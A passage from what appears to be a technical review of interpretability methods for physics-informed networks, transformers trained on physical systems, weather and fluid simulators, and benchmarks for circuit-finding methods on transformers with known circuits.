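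The failed check was on the advection term in the last equation. Patil and colleagues had predicted that every term would become easier to read between layers 3 and 5, and by more than in null networks, but layer 3 already contained most of the advection term. As a negative control, they had also predicted that the result for the size of u would not exceed that of the null networks by their chosen margin of 0.05, and it didn't.

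The diffusion terms are the best evidence that the network represents the equation's terms. The polynomial predicts the advection terms fairly well, so a probe could recover much of them from the output. The polynomial does much worse on the diffusion terms. The comparison is only a rough guide, since the polynomial has 20 terms and the probe uses 128 activations.

### Terms or building blocks?

A probe can recover the diffusion term even if the network never calculates it. Suppose three units in the last layer compute tanh(k(x − s)), tanh(kx) and tanh(k(x + s)). Each is a step at nearly the same place, and a network could use all three to fit a shock. If s is small compared with the width of the step, adding the outer two and subtracting twice the middle one gives almost exactly s² times the curvature of tanh(kx). A probe can therefore read the curvature from units that the network uses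 only to fit the shock.

An untrained network is unlikely to have steep steps where the shock forms, and a PINN trained on another equation will usually have them elsewhere, if at all, so both null networks would be expected to score badly, and they did. Their low scores rule out the possibility that any network of this shape would encode the terms, but leave open whether any network that had learned this solution would encode them, even if it was trained without the equation.

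One of the published results fits this second idea. Probes also predicted the absolute value of the curvature, which is not a term in any of the three equations. Their R² was 0.92–0.98, compared with 0.65–0.81 for the null networks.

Another useful null network would be one of the same design trained directly on the reference solution for u, with no residual in its loss. If probes found the diffusion term there equally well, the result would reflect the shape of the solution rather than the equation. Researchers could also probe for equally sharp quantities that the equation doesn't contain, such as u_xxx in Burgers' equation. Neither test would take much compute, since all of the PhysSAE experiments took about three and a half hours on one graphics card.

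Patil and colleagues claim only that SAE directions align with physical concepts beyond chance, not that the directions are physical variables. They note that all their equations have one space dimension and that all the networks share one design. Because they wrote the predictions themselves, they also say an independent team should repeat the test.

### What single directions capture

A single SAE direction usually captures much less than a probe on the whole layer. For the steepness of the Burgers shock, the probe's R² was 0.85, but the best direction had a correlation of only 0.41, or an R² of about 0.17. In one PINN, the direction that the researchers assigned to the shock's steepness matched the value of u slightly better than the steepness itself. But for the Fisher–KPP equation, which describes a spreading population, the best direction had a correlation of 0.98 with the steepness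 of the population front.

An SAE needs two directions to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, because its activations are never negative. For one component of the Schrödinger soliton, the best single direction explained 35% of the variation. Adding a direction that was active where the component had the opposite sign raised this to 79%, whereas adding a second direction of the same sign raised it only to 40%.

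The SAE directions are not reproducible. Patil and colleagues trained three SAEs on each network and paired their directions as closely as possible. The average cosine similarity was about 0.27, barely above the 0.255 for two random dictionaries. The activation maps were much more consistent. Each direction's map had a counterpart in another SAE, with an average correlation of 0.81–0.86. So an SAE direction in a PINN can't serve as a fixed label for a feature, but its activation map might.

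They attribute this to the layer's low *effective rank*, a measure of how many independent patterns its activations contain. It equals exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of the total variance along principal direction i. If three directions have equal shares and the rest have none, the effective rank is 3. If one has 90% and another has 10%, it is about 1.4. For all 12 equations, the layer's effective rank was between 2.7 and 5.5, although the layer had 128 units. When activations vary in so few ways, many different dictionaries can give nearly the same activation maps.

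The effective rank was not consistently related to a network's accuracy. A low value also doesn't mean the remaining patterns are unimportant, since a shock that occupies a small part of the domain may add little to the total variance.

Other studies have found similar redundancy. In *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026), only 13 of the 20 functions in a PINN's last layer were independent. The output weights could therefore change together in seven independent ways without changing the solution, so the size of a single weight is a poor guide to what its unit contributes. *Physics informed learning of orthogonal features* (2026) raised the effective rank by penalizing units that duplicate one another, so the rank depends on the training method as well as the equation.

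*The Denario project* (2025), which presents AI agents for scientific research, includes an analysis of a physics-informed network for Burgers' equation in two space dimensions. For each of 25 starting conditions, the activations in a ten-unit layer lay close to a flat three-dimensional surface. The conclusion was that the network may have captured the essential physics. But the solution depends on three coordinates, two of space and one of time, so an untrained network might produce a similar surface, and null networks would be needed to check this.

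### What happens when researchers remove a direction?

Patil and colleagues also intervened on the networks by subtracting one SAE direction from a layer's activations and letting the remaining layers run. In the last layer, the result follows from the algebra. If z(x, t) is the activation of the direction d, then subtracting z·d from h changes the output by

Δu = z(x, t) × (w·d).

The term w·d is the same everywhere, apart from a rescaling of the units, so the map of changes is the activation map multiplied by a constant. The experiment therefore adds nothing to what the activation map already showed about where the direction matters.

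They therefore repeated it in layers 3 and 4. For each concept, they marked the fifth of the domain where the concept was largest, so 20% of the change in output would fall there if the effect were evenly spread. When they removed the best-matching direction, an average of 48–49% of the change fell in that region in each of layers 3 to 5. The share was 21–26% for control directions that had a similar total effect on the output but didn't match the concept.

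These figures depend heavily on how the researchers chose the directions. A PINN processes each point separately, so removing a direction can't change the output where that direction is inactive. A direction active mainly where the curvature is large will therefore have most of its effect there, whatever its role in the computation. The later layers can make the change larger at some active points, but the correlation between the changes and the activation maps was still 0.76–0.91.

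The effect on the residual is more informative because it measures whether the edited output still satisfies the equation. The table compares directions that matched a concept with the controls. A value of 2 means that removing the matching direction multiplied the squared residual by twice the factor that removing the control did.

| Equation | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 2.2 | 0.3 |
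| Burgers | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Convection, speed 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Schrödinger | 3.4 | 0.9 |

If matching directions were especially important for satisfying the equation, the values should be consistently above 1, as Patil and colleagues had predicted for two of the held-out equations. Averaged over layers 4 and 5, the value was about 1.1 for the Korteweg–de Vries equation, which describes waves in shallow water, but about 0.1 for Fisher–KPP, where the prediction failed badly.

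They also tested whether removing a direction that matched one term of the equation changed that term the most. It did in about half of the cases, which was no better than the controls. The test is difficult because all the terms depend on u, so any change to the output affects all of them, and because we have no reference value for a PINN with its diffusion term removed. In ISTA, the algorithm gives the exact output expected after each patch, so the test can clearly show that a label is wrong.

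### Can scaling a layer show what it represents?

Patkhedkar, Lakhani and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Inspection and Intervention Tool for Assessing Mechanistic Learning in PINNs*, tried to assign physical quantities to layers. Their tool, GIIT, randomly increases all the weights in a layer, typically by several per cent, and measures the relative change in each quantity. It repeats this test on each layer for 100 rounds, then assigns each quantity to the layer that most often causes the largest change.

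They applied this to one trained PINN for Burgers' equation, with seven weight matrices between its hidden layers. Over the training period, GIIT assigned velocity and viscosity to the sixth matrix and the other five quantities to the seventh. They then repeated the analysis over other time windows, including times later than any in training.

| Time window | Error | Average squared residual | Average position of the winning matrix | Assignments unchanged |
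|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 (training period) | 3.9% | 0.0002 | 6.7 | (baseline) |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 5.4% | 0.0001 | 4.0 | 2 of 7 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 5.9% | 0.03 | 3.4 | 2 of 7 |
| 1 to 2 | 31.8% | 0.33 | 3.3 | 1 of 7 |

Patkhedkar and colleagues interpret this as a shift in the layers' functional roles, and suggest that it could reveal problems before the output gets much worse. But the weights are the same in every row, and most of the assignments changed within the training period, where the residual was small. The results are better evidence that the assignments depend on where we measure them. Limiting the test to times between 0.5 and 0.8 moved the curvature's assignment from the seventh matrix to the first, which shouldn't have happened if the seventh matrix held the curvature.

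Many of the assignments were also weak. For every quantity except viscosity, the top matrix won only 22–35 of the 100 rounds. If all the matrices were equally likely to win, each would win about 14. Two of the seven quantities, u_xx and ν·u_xx, differ only by a constant factor, so their relative changes must be identical and there are at most six separate results.

The result for viscosity was more consistent, with the sixth matrix winning 69 rounds over the training period. However, the response was usually opposite to the physical effect of increasing the viscosity. Patkhedkar and colleagues rightly treat this as a failure and warn that a strong response doesn't establish a physical meaning. The response may be reversed because larger weights make tanh units switch more abruptly, which tends to sharpen the output, whereas viscosity smooths it. This PINN learned the solution for a single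 viscosity and doesn't take viscosity as an input, so it may have no part that represents viscosity.

Scaling a whole layer couldn't show where a network represents a quantity, even with more rounds. In a linear network without biases, multiplying all the weights in any one layer by 1.1 raises u, u_x and u_xx by exactly 10%, whatever that layer does. In a tanh network, the layers differ because of the biases and the nonlinearity of tanh. The test therefore measures how sensitive the output is to each layer at the chosen points, which may still be useful to know.

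Patkhedkar and colleagues also tested a PINN for a damped spring. They report that mass and damping were assigned to different matrices in the training period but to the same matrix at later times. But in their detailed counts, mass and damping also share a matrix in the training period, each assigned to it in 10 of 21 rounds. They didn't run GIIT on null networks and trained only one network per equation, so we can't tell how many of the assignments would appear without the learned solution or after another training run.

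A fairer test of such a tool would use a PINN in which we know where something is represented. The staged training that Zhang and colleagues introduced could provide one. They first train three layers and a temporary output layer to solve the equation. They then discard the output layer, freeze the three layers, and train three more on top before adjusting the whole network together. If the first stage succeeds, a weighted sum of the third layer's activations gives the solution, so the solution must be linearly readable from that layer until the final adjustment. A tool that found it only in later layers during that time would be wrong. The networks are also good enough to be realistic examples, because staged training gave a lower error than ordinary training in 53 of the 58 comparisons that weren't ties.

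## Do transformers and simulators trained on physical data use the known law?

Small transformers trained on oscillating springs probably use a standard numerical method to predict the next position. The evidence is weaker for networks trained on planets, fluids and weather. Researchers can often read the known law's quantities from these networks' activations, but they have rarely shown that the predictions depend on them. These networks learn from examples, as language models do, whereas a PINN has the law in its training objective.

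### Ways to predict a spring

A mass on a spring obeys x″ + 2γx′ + ω²x = 0, where x is its position, ω sets how fast it oscillates and γ measures the friction. *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024) trained 25 small transformers on simulated springs without friction (γ = 0). Each network received a series of positions and velocities at equal time steps and had to predict the next pair. Both ω and the time step varied between series, so the network had to infer how each spring moved from the earlier points.

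If s = (x, v) holds the position and velocity, the law becomes s′ = As, where A is now a matrix that describes the spring:

A = [[0, 1], [−ω², −2γ]].

The researchers considered three numerical methods for calculating the next state. Each one needs a different matrix as an intermediate step.

| Method | Next state | Intermediate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear multistep | A weighted sum of several earlier states and of AΔt times those states | AΔt |
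| Taylor expansion | Σ (AΔt)ʲ/j! · sₙ, cut off after a few terms | (AΔt)ʲ |
| Matrix exponential | exp(AΔt) · sₙ | exp(AΔt) |

Without friction, the matrix exponential is

exp(AΔt) = [[cos ωΔt, sin(ωΔt)/ω], [−ω sin ωΔt, cos ωΔt]],

which gives the exact answer for a step of any length. The other two are accurate only for short steps. For example, suppose ω = 1 and we release the mass from x = 1 at rest. After a step of length 1, the exact state is (0.54, −0.84), and a Taylor expansion up to j = 3 gives (0.50, −0.83). After a step of length 3, the exact state is (−0.99, −0.14), but the expansion gives (−3.5, 1.5). The training data included steps as long as a full cycle, so a network that is accurate on all of them can't be relying on a short Taylor expansion.

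### Choosing between the methods

Kantamneni and colleagues used four criteria:

- A linear probe can predict the intermediate from the activations.
- Networks that encode the intermediate better also make better predictions.
- A regression in the opposite direction, from the intermediate to the activations, explains most of the activations' variance.
- Replacing the activations with the values that this reverse regression predicts leaves the network working, and calculating those values for a different time step or frequency changes the output accordingly.

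They developed these criteria on a simpler task, in which a network sees examples of y = wx and has to infer w. They tried to make 25 networks behave as if w were 0.5, which worked fully in four and partly in five. A failure may mean that the network doesn't compute w, rather than that the test is faulty. Given one example (x₁, y₁), a network can predict y₂ as (y₁/x₁)x₂ or as (x₂/x₁)y₁, and only the first calculation produces w along the way.

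For the frictionless spring, the matrix exponential did best on every criterion.

| Criterion | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion (j = 3) | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding in the best case (R²) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between encoding and performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Variance explained in the best case | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Share of networks still working after replacement | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

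The network counted as "still working" if it did better than guessing the average, which is a weak test. But errors after the replacement were about ten times smaller with the matrix exponential than with the other methods.

The other two methods also score fairly high, partly because all three intermediates depend on the same two numbers, ω and Δt. Without friction, for instance, (AΔt)³ equals −(ωΔt)² times AΔt. To check how much this matters, the researchers generated artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone. The other two intermediates got about the same encoding and variance scores on these activations as on the real networks, so their scores may be by-products of the matrix exponential.

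Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that the transformers likely use the matrix exponential, though perhaps along with other methods. A method missing from their list could also pass the tests. Without friction, the positions satisfy

xₙ₊₁ = 2cos(ωΔt) xₙ − xₙ₋₁

exactly, and so do the velocities. This rule needs only cos(ωΔt), which is the diagonal entry of the matrix exponential. A network that used it could therefore keep working when researchers insert activations calculated from the whole matrix. Changing only the off-diagonal entries would help to separate the two methods, because this rule ignores them.

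The results for springs with friction were much weaker. The best encoding score fell to 0.54, and all three intermediates together explained less than a quarter of the variance. The transformers still made good predictions. Some had trained only on springs that oscillate as they slow down, but could also predict springs with enough friction to return to rest without oscillating. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that these networks might use a method not on the list.

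### Do orbit models learn Newton's law?

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a transformer that predicts orbits also learns about the force. They trained one with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions on new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999.

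Their test, an *inductive bias probe*, examines how the network extrapolates after *fine-tuning* (further training on a small new dataset), rather than examining its activations. The researchers made 100 such datasets, in which the answers were simple functions of the Newtonian state: the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that organised orbits by this state should give similar answers for similar states. This network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

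They also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the gravitational force, then used *symbolic regression* to search for a short formula that fit its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). As a control, they applied the same procedure to a simple model that received the true state, and it recovered the correct law, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², all five times.

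The control had an advantage because it received the planet's mass. That mass hardly affects the planet's orbit, so the transformer could not have inferred it from the positions. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two observations from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, where the motion reveals the masses, and again got a nonsensical law, so the missing information probably isn't the whole explanation.

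They think the transformer relies on shortcuts that are good enough for its original task. Their experiments with the board game Othello support this. When they fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, the board it produced was often wrong but still gave the right set of legal next moves.

### Did the test erase the physics?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning destroyed what Vafa and colleagues were trying to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment with the transformer's weights frozen, fitting a linear probe to its activations. The table shows how well different methods predicted the force in 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range.

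| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw inputs | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged transformer | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole transformer | 0.05 |

After full fine-tuning, distance from the star and speed were harder to read from the units that changed most, while mass was as easy to read as before. The researchers attribute the decline to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass.

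This is good evidence that fine-tuning can hide information, but weaker evidence that the transformer had learned Newton's law. The researchers chose the best layer using the same 50 test sets, which may have made the probe look better than it is. The formula they extracted from it adds a 1/r² term to a remainder that depends on distance and mass, whereas Newton's law is a single product. An untrained transformer would also be a stricter control than the raw inputs, since a probe can sometimes recover smooth quantities from random layers, as happened with the heat equation.

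The two results are compatible, because a probe can recover the force from the activations even if the network doesn't use the force when it learns a new task. Vafa and colleagues give this limitation of probes as a reason to prefer their own test.

### Kepler or Newton?

Another reply, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), accepts that the original transformer failed and looks for the cause. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own learned vector, with no initial information about which bins were neighbours. In the published transformer, a linear probe could predict a bin's position from its vector with an R² of only 0.86, and points on a circular orbit became four blurred clouds. With positions represented this poorly, the network would have difficulty calculating distances, let alone forces.

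Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

They conclude that a network given a long history of positions becomes Keplerian, meaning that it fits an ellipse to all the points and continues the curve. A network given only two positions has to work out the force instead. The Keplerian networks made better long-range predictions because using many points reduces the effect of noise, so accurate prediction doesn't necessarily favour the force-based method.

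The earlier probe's correlation of 0.91 is an R² of about 0.83, which is lower than the score for force in the networks that Liu and colleagues consider Keplerian. The experiments used different data and test conditions, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a score in this range isn't enough to identify a Newtonian network.

Even 0.999 may not be enough. For a short time step, the acceleration is approximately

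(rₙ₊₁ − 2rₙ + rₙ₋₁)/Δt²,

where r is the planet's position. This is a weighted sum of two inputs and the output. If a layer holds both past positions and the prediction, a linear probe can therefore recover the components of the force, however the network made the prediction. The approximation is poor when a planet passes close to the star, so it may not account for the whole score. The study used only linear probes. An intervention would be more convincing: increase the supposed force inside the network and check whether the next position moves towards the star by the amount that Newton's law predicts.

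### A weather model

Researchers know the equations of fluid motion that underlie the weather, but most of the things forecasters talk about, such as cyclones, are not terms in them. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained sparse autoencoders on GraphCast, Google DeepMind's forecasting network. One autoencoder had 4,096 directions, of which at most 32 could be active at any location.

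MacMillan and Ouellette compared the directions with maps on which people had marked tropical cyclones. The best direction had an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single unit. A score of 1 would mean finding every cyclone with no false alarms. Other directions followed the edge of the Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, although GraphCast receives no data on ice. MacMillan and Ouellette point out that the match with sea ice is only a correlation. A direction that responded to the cold air over the ice might look similar.

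They also trained an SAE on a randomly initialised GraphCast. Its directions had daily and seasonal cycles too, so finding these cycles in the trained network isn't evidence that it has learned anything. The trained network's directions looked more like weather patterns, while the untrained network's mostly marked fixed regions of the globe. This comparison was made by eye, and a cyclone score for the untrained network would be a stricter test.

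MacMillan and Ouellette then tried *steering*, an intervention meant to change the output in a chosen way. They recognised that their cyclone direction might merely detect strong rotation. Increasing its activation strengthened the predicted storm, and reducing it weakened the storm. They also checked the altered forecasts against a conservation law and the balance of forces, a stricter test than judging by eye whether a storm looks realistic, and found them physically consistent. But the later layers have learned from realistic weather and may restore the balance after almost any moderate change, so the result is better evidence about the network as a whole than about what one direction means.

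### Fluid simulators

The equations are easier to use as a reference in simulations. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predict the next state of a simulated fluid, and used a probe to read the fluid's total internal energy from the networks. In a turbulent gas layer, the correct energy density is 1.5P, where P is the pressure. Symbolic regression on the probe gave 1.48P, and the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with the true energy, compared with only 0.32 for a linear probe on the raw inputs.

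That difference is misleading, because pressure is one of the raw inputs. Adding up the pressure and multiplying by 1.5 gives the current energy exactly, so a linear probe on the inputs should have done very well. It probably failed because it had to learn a separate weight for every location, while the probe on the network used the same weights everywhere. Giving both probes shared weights would show whether the network added anything.

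In a simulated red supergiant star, the formula was 1.45P + 0.42ρv², where ρ is the gas's density and v is its speed towards or away from the centre. The researchers call the extra term a valid correction because it has the right units. Having the right units makes the term plausible but doesn't confirm it, and internal energy by definition excludes the energy of the gas's overall motion.

The networks predicted the third simulation, of a supernova, badly, and the linear probe's correlation with the energy was about 0.2 at best. Full fine-tuning raised this correlation to 0.71, so fine-tuning can create an ability as well as erase one.

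Hu and Liu (2025), in *Interpreting CFD Surrogates through Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a network that simulates flow around a cylinder. They calculated the fluid's vorticity, or local rotation, at each point. Of the points where the main SAE directions were most active, 70% were in the top 10% by vorticity, compared with 64% of points chosen by the overall size of their activations, 57% for principal components and 10% for random points. The SAE's advantage over activation size is therefore small. Hu and Liu did not run an intervention or test a null network. A null network would have been useful because the network is told which points lie on a wall, so an untrained version might also respond strongly around the cylinder.

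A later study, *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (Hu, Glatt and Liu, 2026), did intervene. Vortices form behind a cylinder in a regular rhythm, and a simulator can predict the right pattern slightly too early or too late. The researchers looked for pairs of SAE directions whose values rise and fall like a cosine and a sine. Rotating a pair with values (cos θ, sin θ) by an angle φ gives (cos(θ + φ), sin(θ + φ)), which moves the cycle forward without changing its strength. Scaling the directions, adding a constant or holding them fixed had no effect or made the predictions much worse.

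Rotation reduced the squared error by 26% with SAE directions, 16% with principal components and 4% with the raw activations. The comparison is fair because the procedure was otherwise the same. But the target was the simulator's own output shifted in time, and the researchers optimised the rotation to match it. The result therefore supports using SAE directions for control, but doesn't test whether they correspond to anything in the equations of fluid flow.

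An ordinary SAE also has trouble with patterns that move, as vortices do. *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators* (Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar, 2025) introduces an SAE that represents where a pattern occurs separately from which pattern it is. It uses *neural operators*, networks that process whole functions and can work at different resolutions. When a handwritten digit moved across a picture, the new SAE kept using the same directions, while an ordinary SAE kept switching to different ones. The new SAE might suit fluid simulators, but the experiments used pictures, so they provide no evidence about networks trained on physics.

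### Recovering a known concept or discovering a new one

In all these studies, researchers knew what they were hoping to find. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, asked whether a trained network could also teach us about its data. They trained networks to predict properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei from the number of protons, Z, and neutrons, N. (The networks were simplified transformers whose attention treats every input equally.) The main property was the binding energy, which is the energy needed to take the nucleus apart. Physicists have a good approximation for it, dating from 1935:

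E = a₁A − a₂A^(2/3) − a₃(Z² − Z)/A^(1/3) − a₄(N − Z)²/A + δ.

Here A is the total number of protons and neutrons, δ depends on whether Z and N are odd or even, and the other constants come from measurements.

Each value of Z and N has its own learned vector. When the researchers plotted these vectors along their main directions of variation, successive numbers formed a helix. Such plots can show waves even when the data contain none, so the researchers looked for further evidence. They found that odd and even numbers separated, which they wouldn't expect from noise, and that keeping only a few main directions preserved most of the network's accuracy. Stretching the helix shifted the predicted energies by a constant, somewhat like the formula's first term. Widening it made the energy fall off more sharply on either side of its peak, much as the (N − Z)² term does.

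In the most informative comparison, the researchers trained a network on energies calculated from the formula instead of measured ones, and it developed a similar helix. The formula was the only source of that network's data, so this links the helix to known physics but also means it isn't evidence of anything beyond the formula. Somebody who didn't already know the formula wouldn't have found it from the helix, since the researchers used the known terms to interpret the helix's length and width.

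The same comparison could test whether an interpretability method can discover physics missing from the formula. The formula leaves out nuclear shells, which make nuclei with certain numbers of protons or neutrons, such as 50 or 82, unusually stable. Researchers could look for structure that appears in networks trained on measurements but not in networks trained on the formula. The method would pass if it identified these numbers without guidance on what to look for.

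## How are circuit-finding methods tested on transformers with a known mechanism?

Researchers write a short program, put it into a transformer's weights, and run a circuit-finding method on the network. They then compare the connections the method reports with the ones the program uses. The internal computation is therefore known, unlike in the transformers trained on springs and planets. In the latest tests, the best methods rank the true connections above most of the others, but circuits of the right size still miss about two-fifths of the true ones.

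### Compiling a program into weights

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, a language whose instructions match what the parts of a transformer can do. For each position in its input, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers move information between positions, while MLP layers work on each position separately. Tracr turns each RASP instruction into an attention or MLP layer, gives every variable its own place in the residual stream, and orders the layers so that each result is computed before another layer uses it.

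One of the programs that Lindner and colleagues compiled sorts a list of different numbers. For each number, it counts how many others are smaller, which gives the number's place in the sorted list, starting from zero. For the list 3, 1, 2, the counts are 2, 0 and 1.

Attention computes averages, so it can't count directly. Instead, the first attention layer averages over the smaller numbers and a marker at the start of the list. The marker has the value 1 and the numbers have the value 0, so with w smaller numbers the average is 1/(1 + w). The next layer converts this average into the count.

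| Layer | Calculation | First position | Second position | Third position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| First attention | a = 1/(1 + w) | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| First MLP | w = 1/a − 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Second attention | Fetches the number whose count matches this position | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Second MLP | Nothing | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A circuit-finding method should therefore report the connection from the first attention layer to the first MLP, and leave out the second MLP.

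The weights of compiled transformers are very different from those of trained ones. Gupta and colleagues point out that most of the weights and activations are zero and that no two variables share a direction, whereas trained networks seem to store many features in overlapping directions. A method could do well just by exploiting these simpler properties. Lindner and colleagues therefore treat compiled networks as a minimum bar for methods, and add that some methods might fail unfairly because they rely on properties that only trained networks have.

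"Tracr: Compiled Transformers as a Laboratory for Interpretability" tried to make its compiled networks more realistic by training a matrix that squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions, with all the other weights fixed. The network that computes the fraction of x's still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. The sorting network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. It seemed to store each number's target place as a single quantity, whereas the compiled version had a separate dimension for every possible place, so the program no longer described the network exactly.

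### Training a network around a known circuit

The training method from the two-pixel blur example is called *interchange intervention training*. Here it assigns each of the program's variables to one part of a new network and penalises the network when it responds wrongly to swaps.

This can leave other parts of the network doing unintended work. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a program that computes 3x + 2 and a network that adds up the outputs of three parts. The part assigned to the program's variable computes 3x + 2, and the two spare parts compute x and −x. The spare outputs cancel, so the network's answers are correct, and swapping the assigned part has the correct effect. But swapping only the part that computes x changes the answer. A method that reported this part would get a lower score even though it described the network correctly.

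They therefore introduced *strict* interchange intervention training, which penalises three kinds of error. For example, the program might compute the fraction of x's so far, with "xacx" as the main input and "axxc" as the source of the values to swap in.

- **Wrong response to a swap.** Training replaces the program's marks for "xacx" (1, 0, 0, 1) with those for "axxc" (0, 1, 1, 0), and makes the same swap in the part of the network assigned to the marks. The program now returns 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, and the network should too.
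- **Any response to a swap in a spare part.** Training replaces the output of a part with no assigned variable. The network should still return the answer for "xacx", which is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.
- **Wrong answers without a swap.** The network should also give this answer when nothing has changed.

In a later version, training swaps a random half of the spare parts at once, so they can't act as backups for one another.

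InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers trained in this way. GPT-4 wrote the programs for 26 of them, and the programs for another 59 come from TracrBench, a 2024 collection of RASP programs paired with example inputs and outputs. The last transformer performs *indirect object identification*, which means it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the name that appears only once. Its circuit is a simplified version of one that researchers had proposed for GPT-2, an early language model.

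Strictly trained networks have weights much closer to those of ordinary networks than compiled networks do. For the program that computes the fraction of x's, Gupta and colleagues compared each network's distribution of weights with that of a network trained only on the task. The divergence was 0.16 for the strictly trained network and 6.87 for the compiled one, where zero means identical distributions. A similar distribution doesn't show that the weights are arranged in a natural way. Gupta and colleagues also ran a circuit-finding method on all three types of network and measured how accuracy fell as it removed more parts. The results for ordinary networks correlated at 0.80 with those for strictly trained networks and at 0.57 with those for compiled ones.

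Strict training also makes the ground truth less certain than compiling does. Swapping the outputs of spare parts or replacing them with averages had almost no effect, but setting some of them to zero had large effects. One likely reason is that the training lets a spare part add a constant to the output, which zeroing removes. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, though they note that zeroing is widely considered unreliable.

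### Scores against a known circuit

Most methods score each connection and keep the ones that score above a cut-off, so precision and recall depend on the cut-off. The usual summary is the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen true connection scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives about 0.5.

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 networks:

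- ACDC is the search that works backwards from the output, as in the ISTA example.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all the connections at once from gradients.
- EAP-IG averages the gradients along a path between two inputs, as Integrated Gradients does.
- Edge subnetwork probing trains a mask that switches off as many connections as possible while preserving the output.
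- Node subnetwork probing does the same with whole parts of the network.

ACDC did best, although its lead over EAP-IG was not statistically significant. A randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen EAP score 91% of the time. Earlier tests on circuits worked out by hand found little difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, but here ACDC was clearly better than the node version of subnetwork probing. Gupta and colleagues suggest that EAP did badly because strict training left the networks with very small gradients. If so, EAP's poor result is partly due to how they made the testbed.

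In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) reran these methods on 16 networks, 15 of them from InterpBench, and added two methods of their own. The first trains a *graph neural network*, which passes information between connected items, on 25 transformers with known circuits and then applies it to new transformers. The second adapts PGExplainer, a method for explaining graph neural networks, and trains a new explainer for each transformer without using the known circuit.

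| Method | AUROC | Precision | Recall | Distance from the full network's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.043 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.054 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.168 |
| Graph neural network | 0.945 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.179 |
| PGExplainer | 0.887 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.105 |
| Edge subnetwork probing | 0.855 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.047 |
| Node subnetwork probing | 0.848 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.138 |

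Precision and recall are for circuits no larger than the true one. The last column is an average over the 16 networks and the others are medians. (The graph neural network's AUROC comes from a different version than its other scores.)

A method can have an AUROC above 0.9 but mediocre precision because true connections are rare (5.7% of the total in the median network). Suppose a network has 262 connections, 15 of them true, and a method ranks 15 false connections first and the 15 true ones next. Its AUROC is 232/247, or 0.94, but a circuit made of its top 15 connections contains no true ones.

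The ranking of the methods also depends on how researchers calculate the AUROC. The table uses every possible cut-off, but Tan and colleagues prefer ten fixed circuit sizes, which puts EAP-IG first, PGExplainer second (0.950) and the graph neural network third (0.946). When they stopped the graph neural network from passing information between connections, its score fell to 0.926.

### The cost of a known circuit

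Training a network for InterpBench usually took one to eight hours on one graphics card, but training often fails. Tan and colleagues tried to add networks for 30 more TracrBench programs, and only eight were usable. For 21 of the others, the trained network did not reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, and the remaining program took too long to compile.

Tan and colleagues also found much less variety in InterpBench than its size suggests. Of the 84 networks they considered, 48 had the same circuit as one of eight others, probably because many of the programs only apply a function to each item separately. Adding one to every number and cubing every number, for instance, need different weights but can use the same connections. Repeated circuits matter little when researchers test one network at a time, but a method that learns from known circuits could score well by memorizing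 them. Tan and colleagues therefore removed the duplicates and kept related networks out of the test set.

### Scores without a known circuit

For ordinary language models, researchers score a circuit's *faithfulness* instead. The toolkit paper *CircuitKIT* (2026) defines this as whether a circuit still reproduces the behaviour when researchers replace everything outside it with zeros, averages or values from another input.

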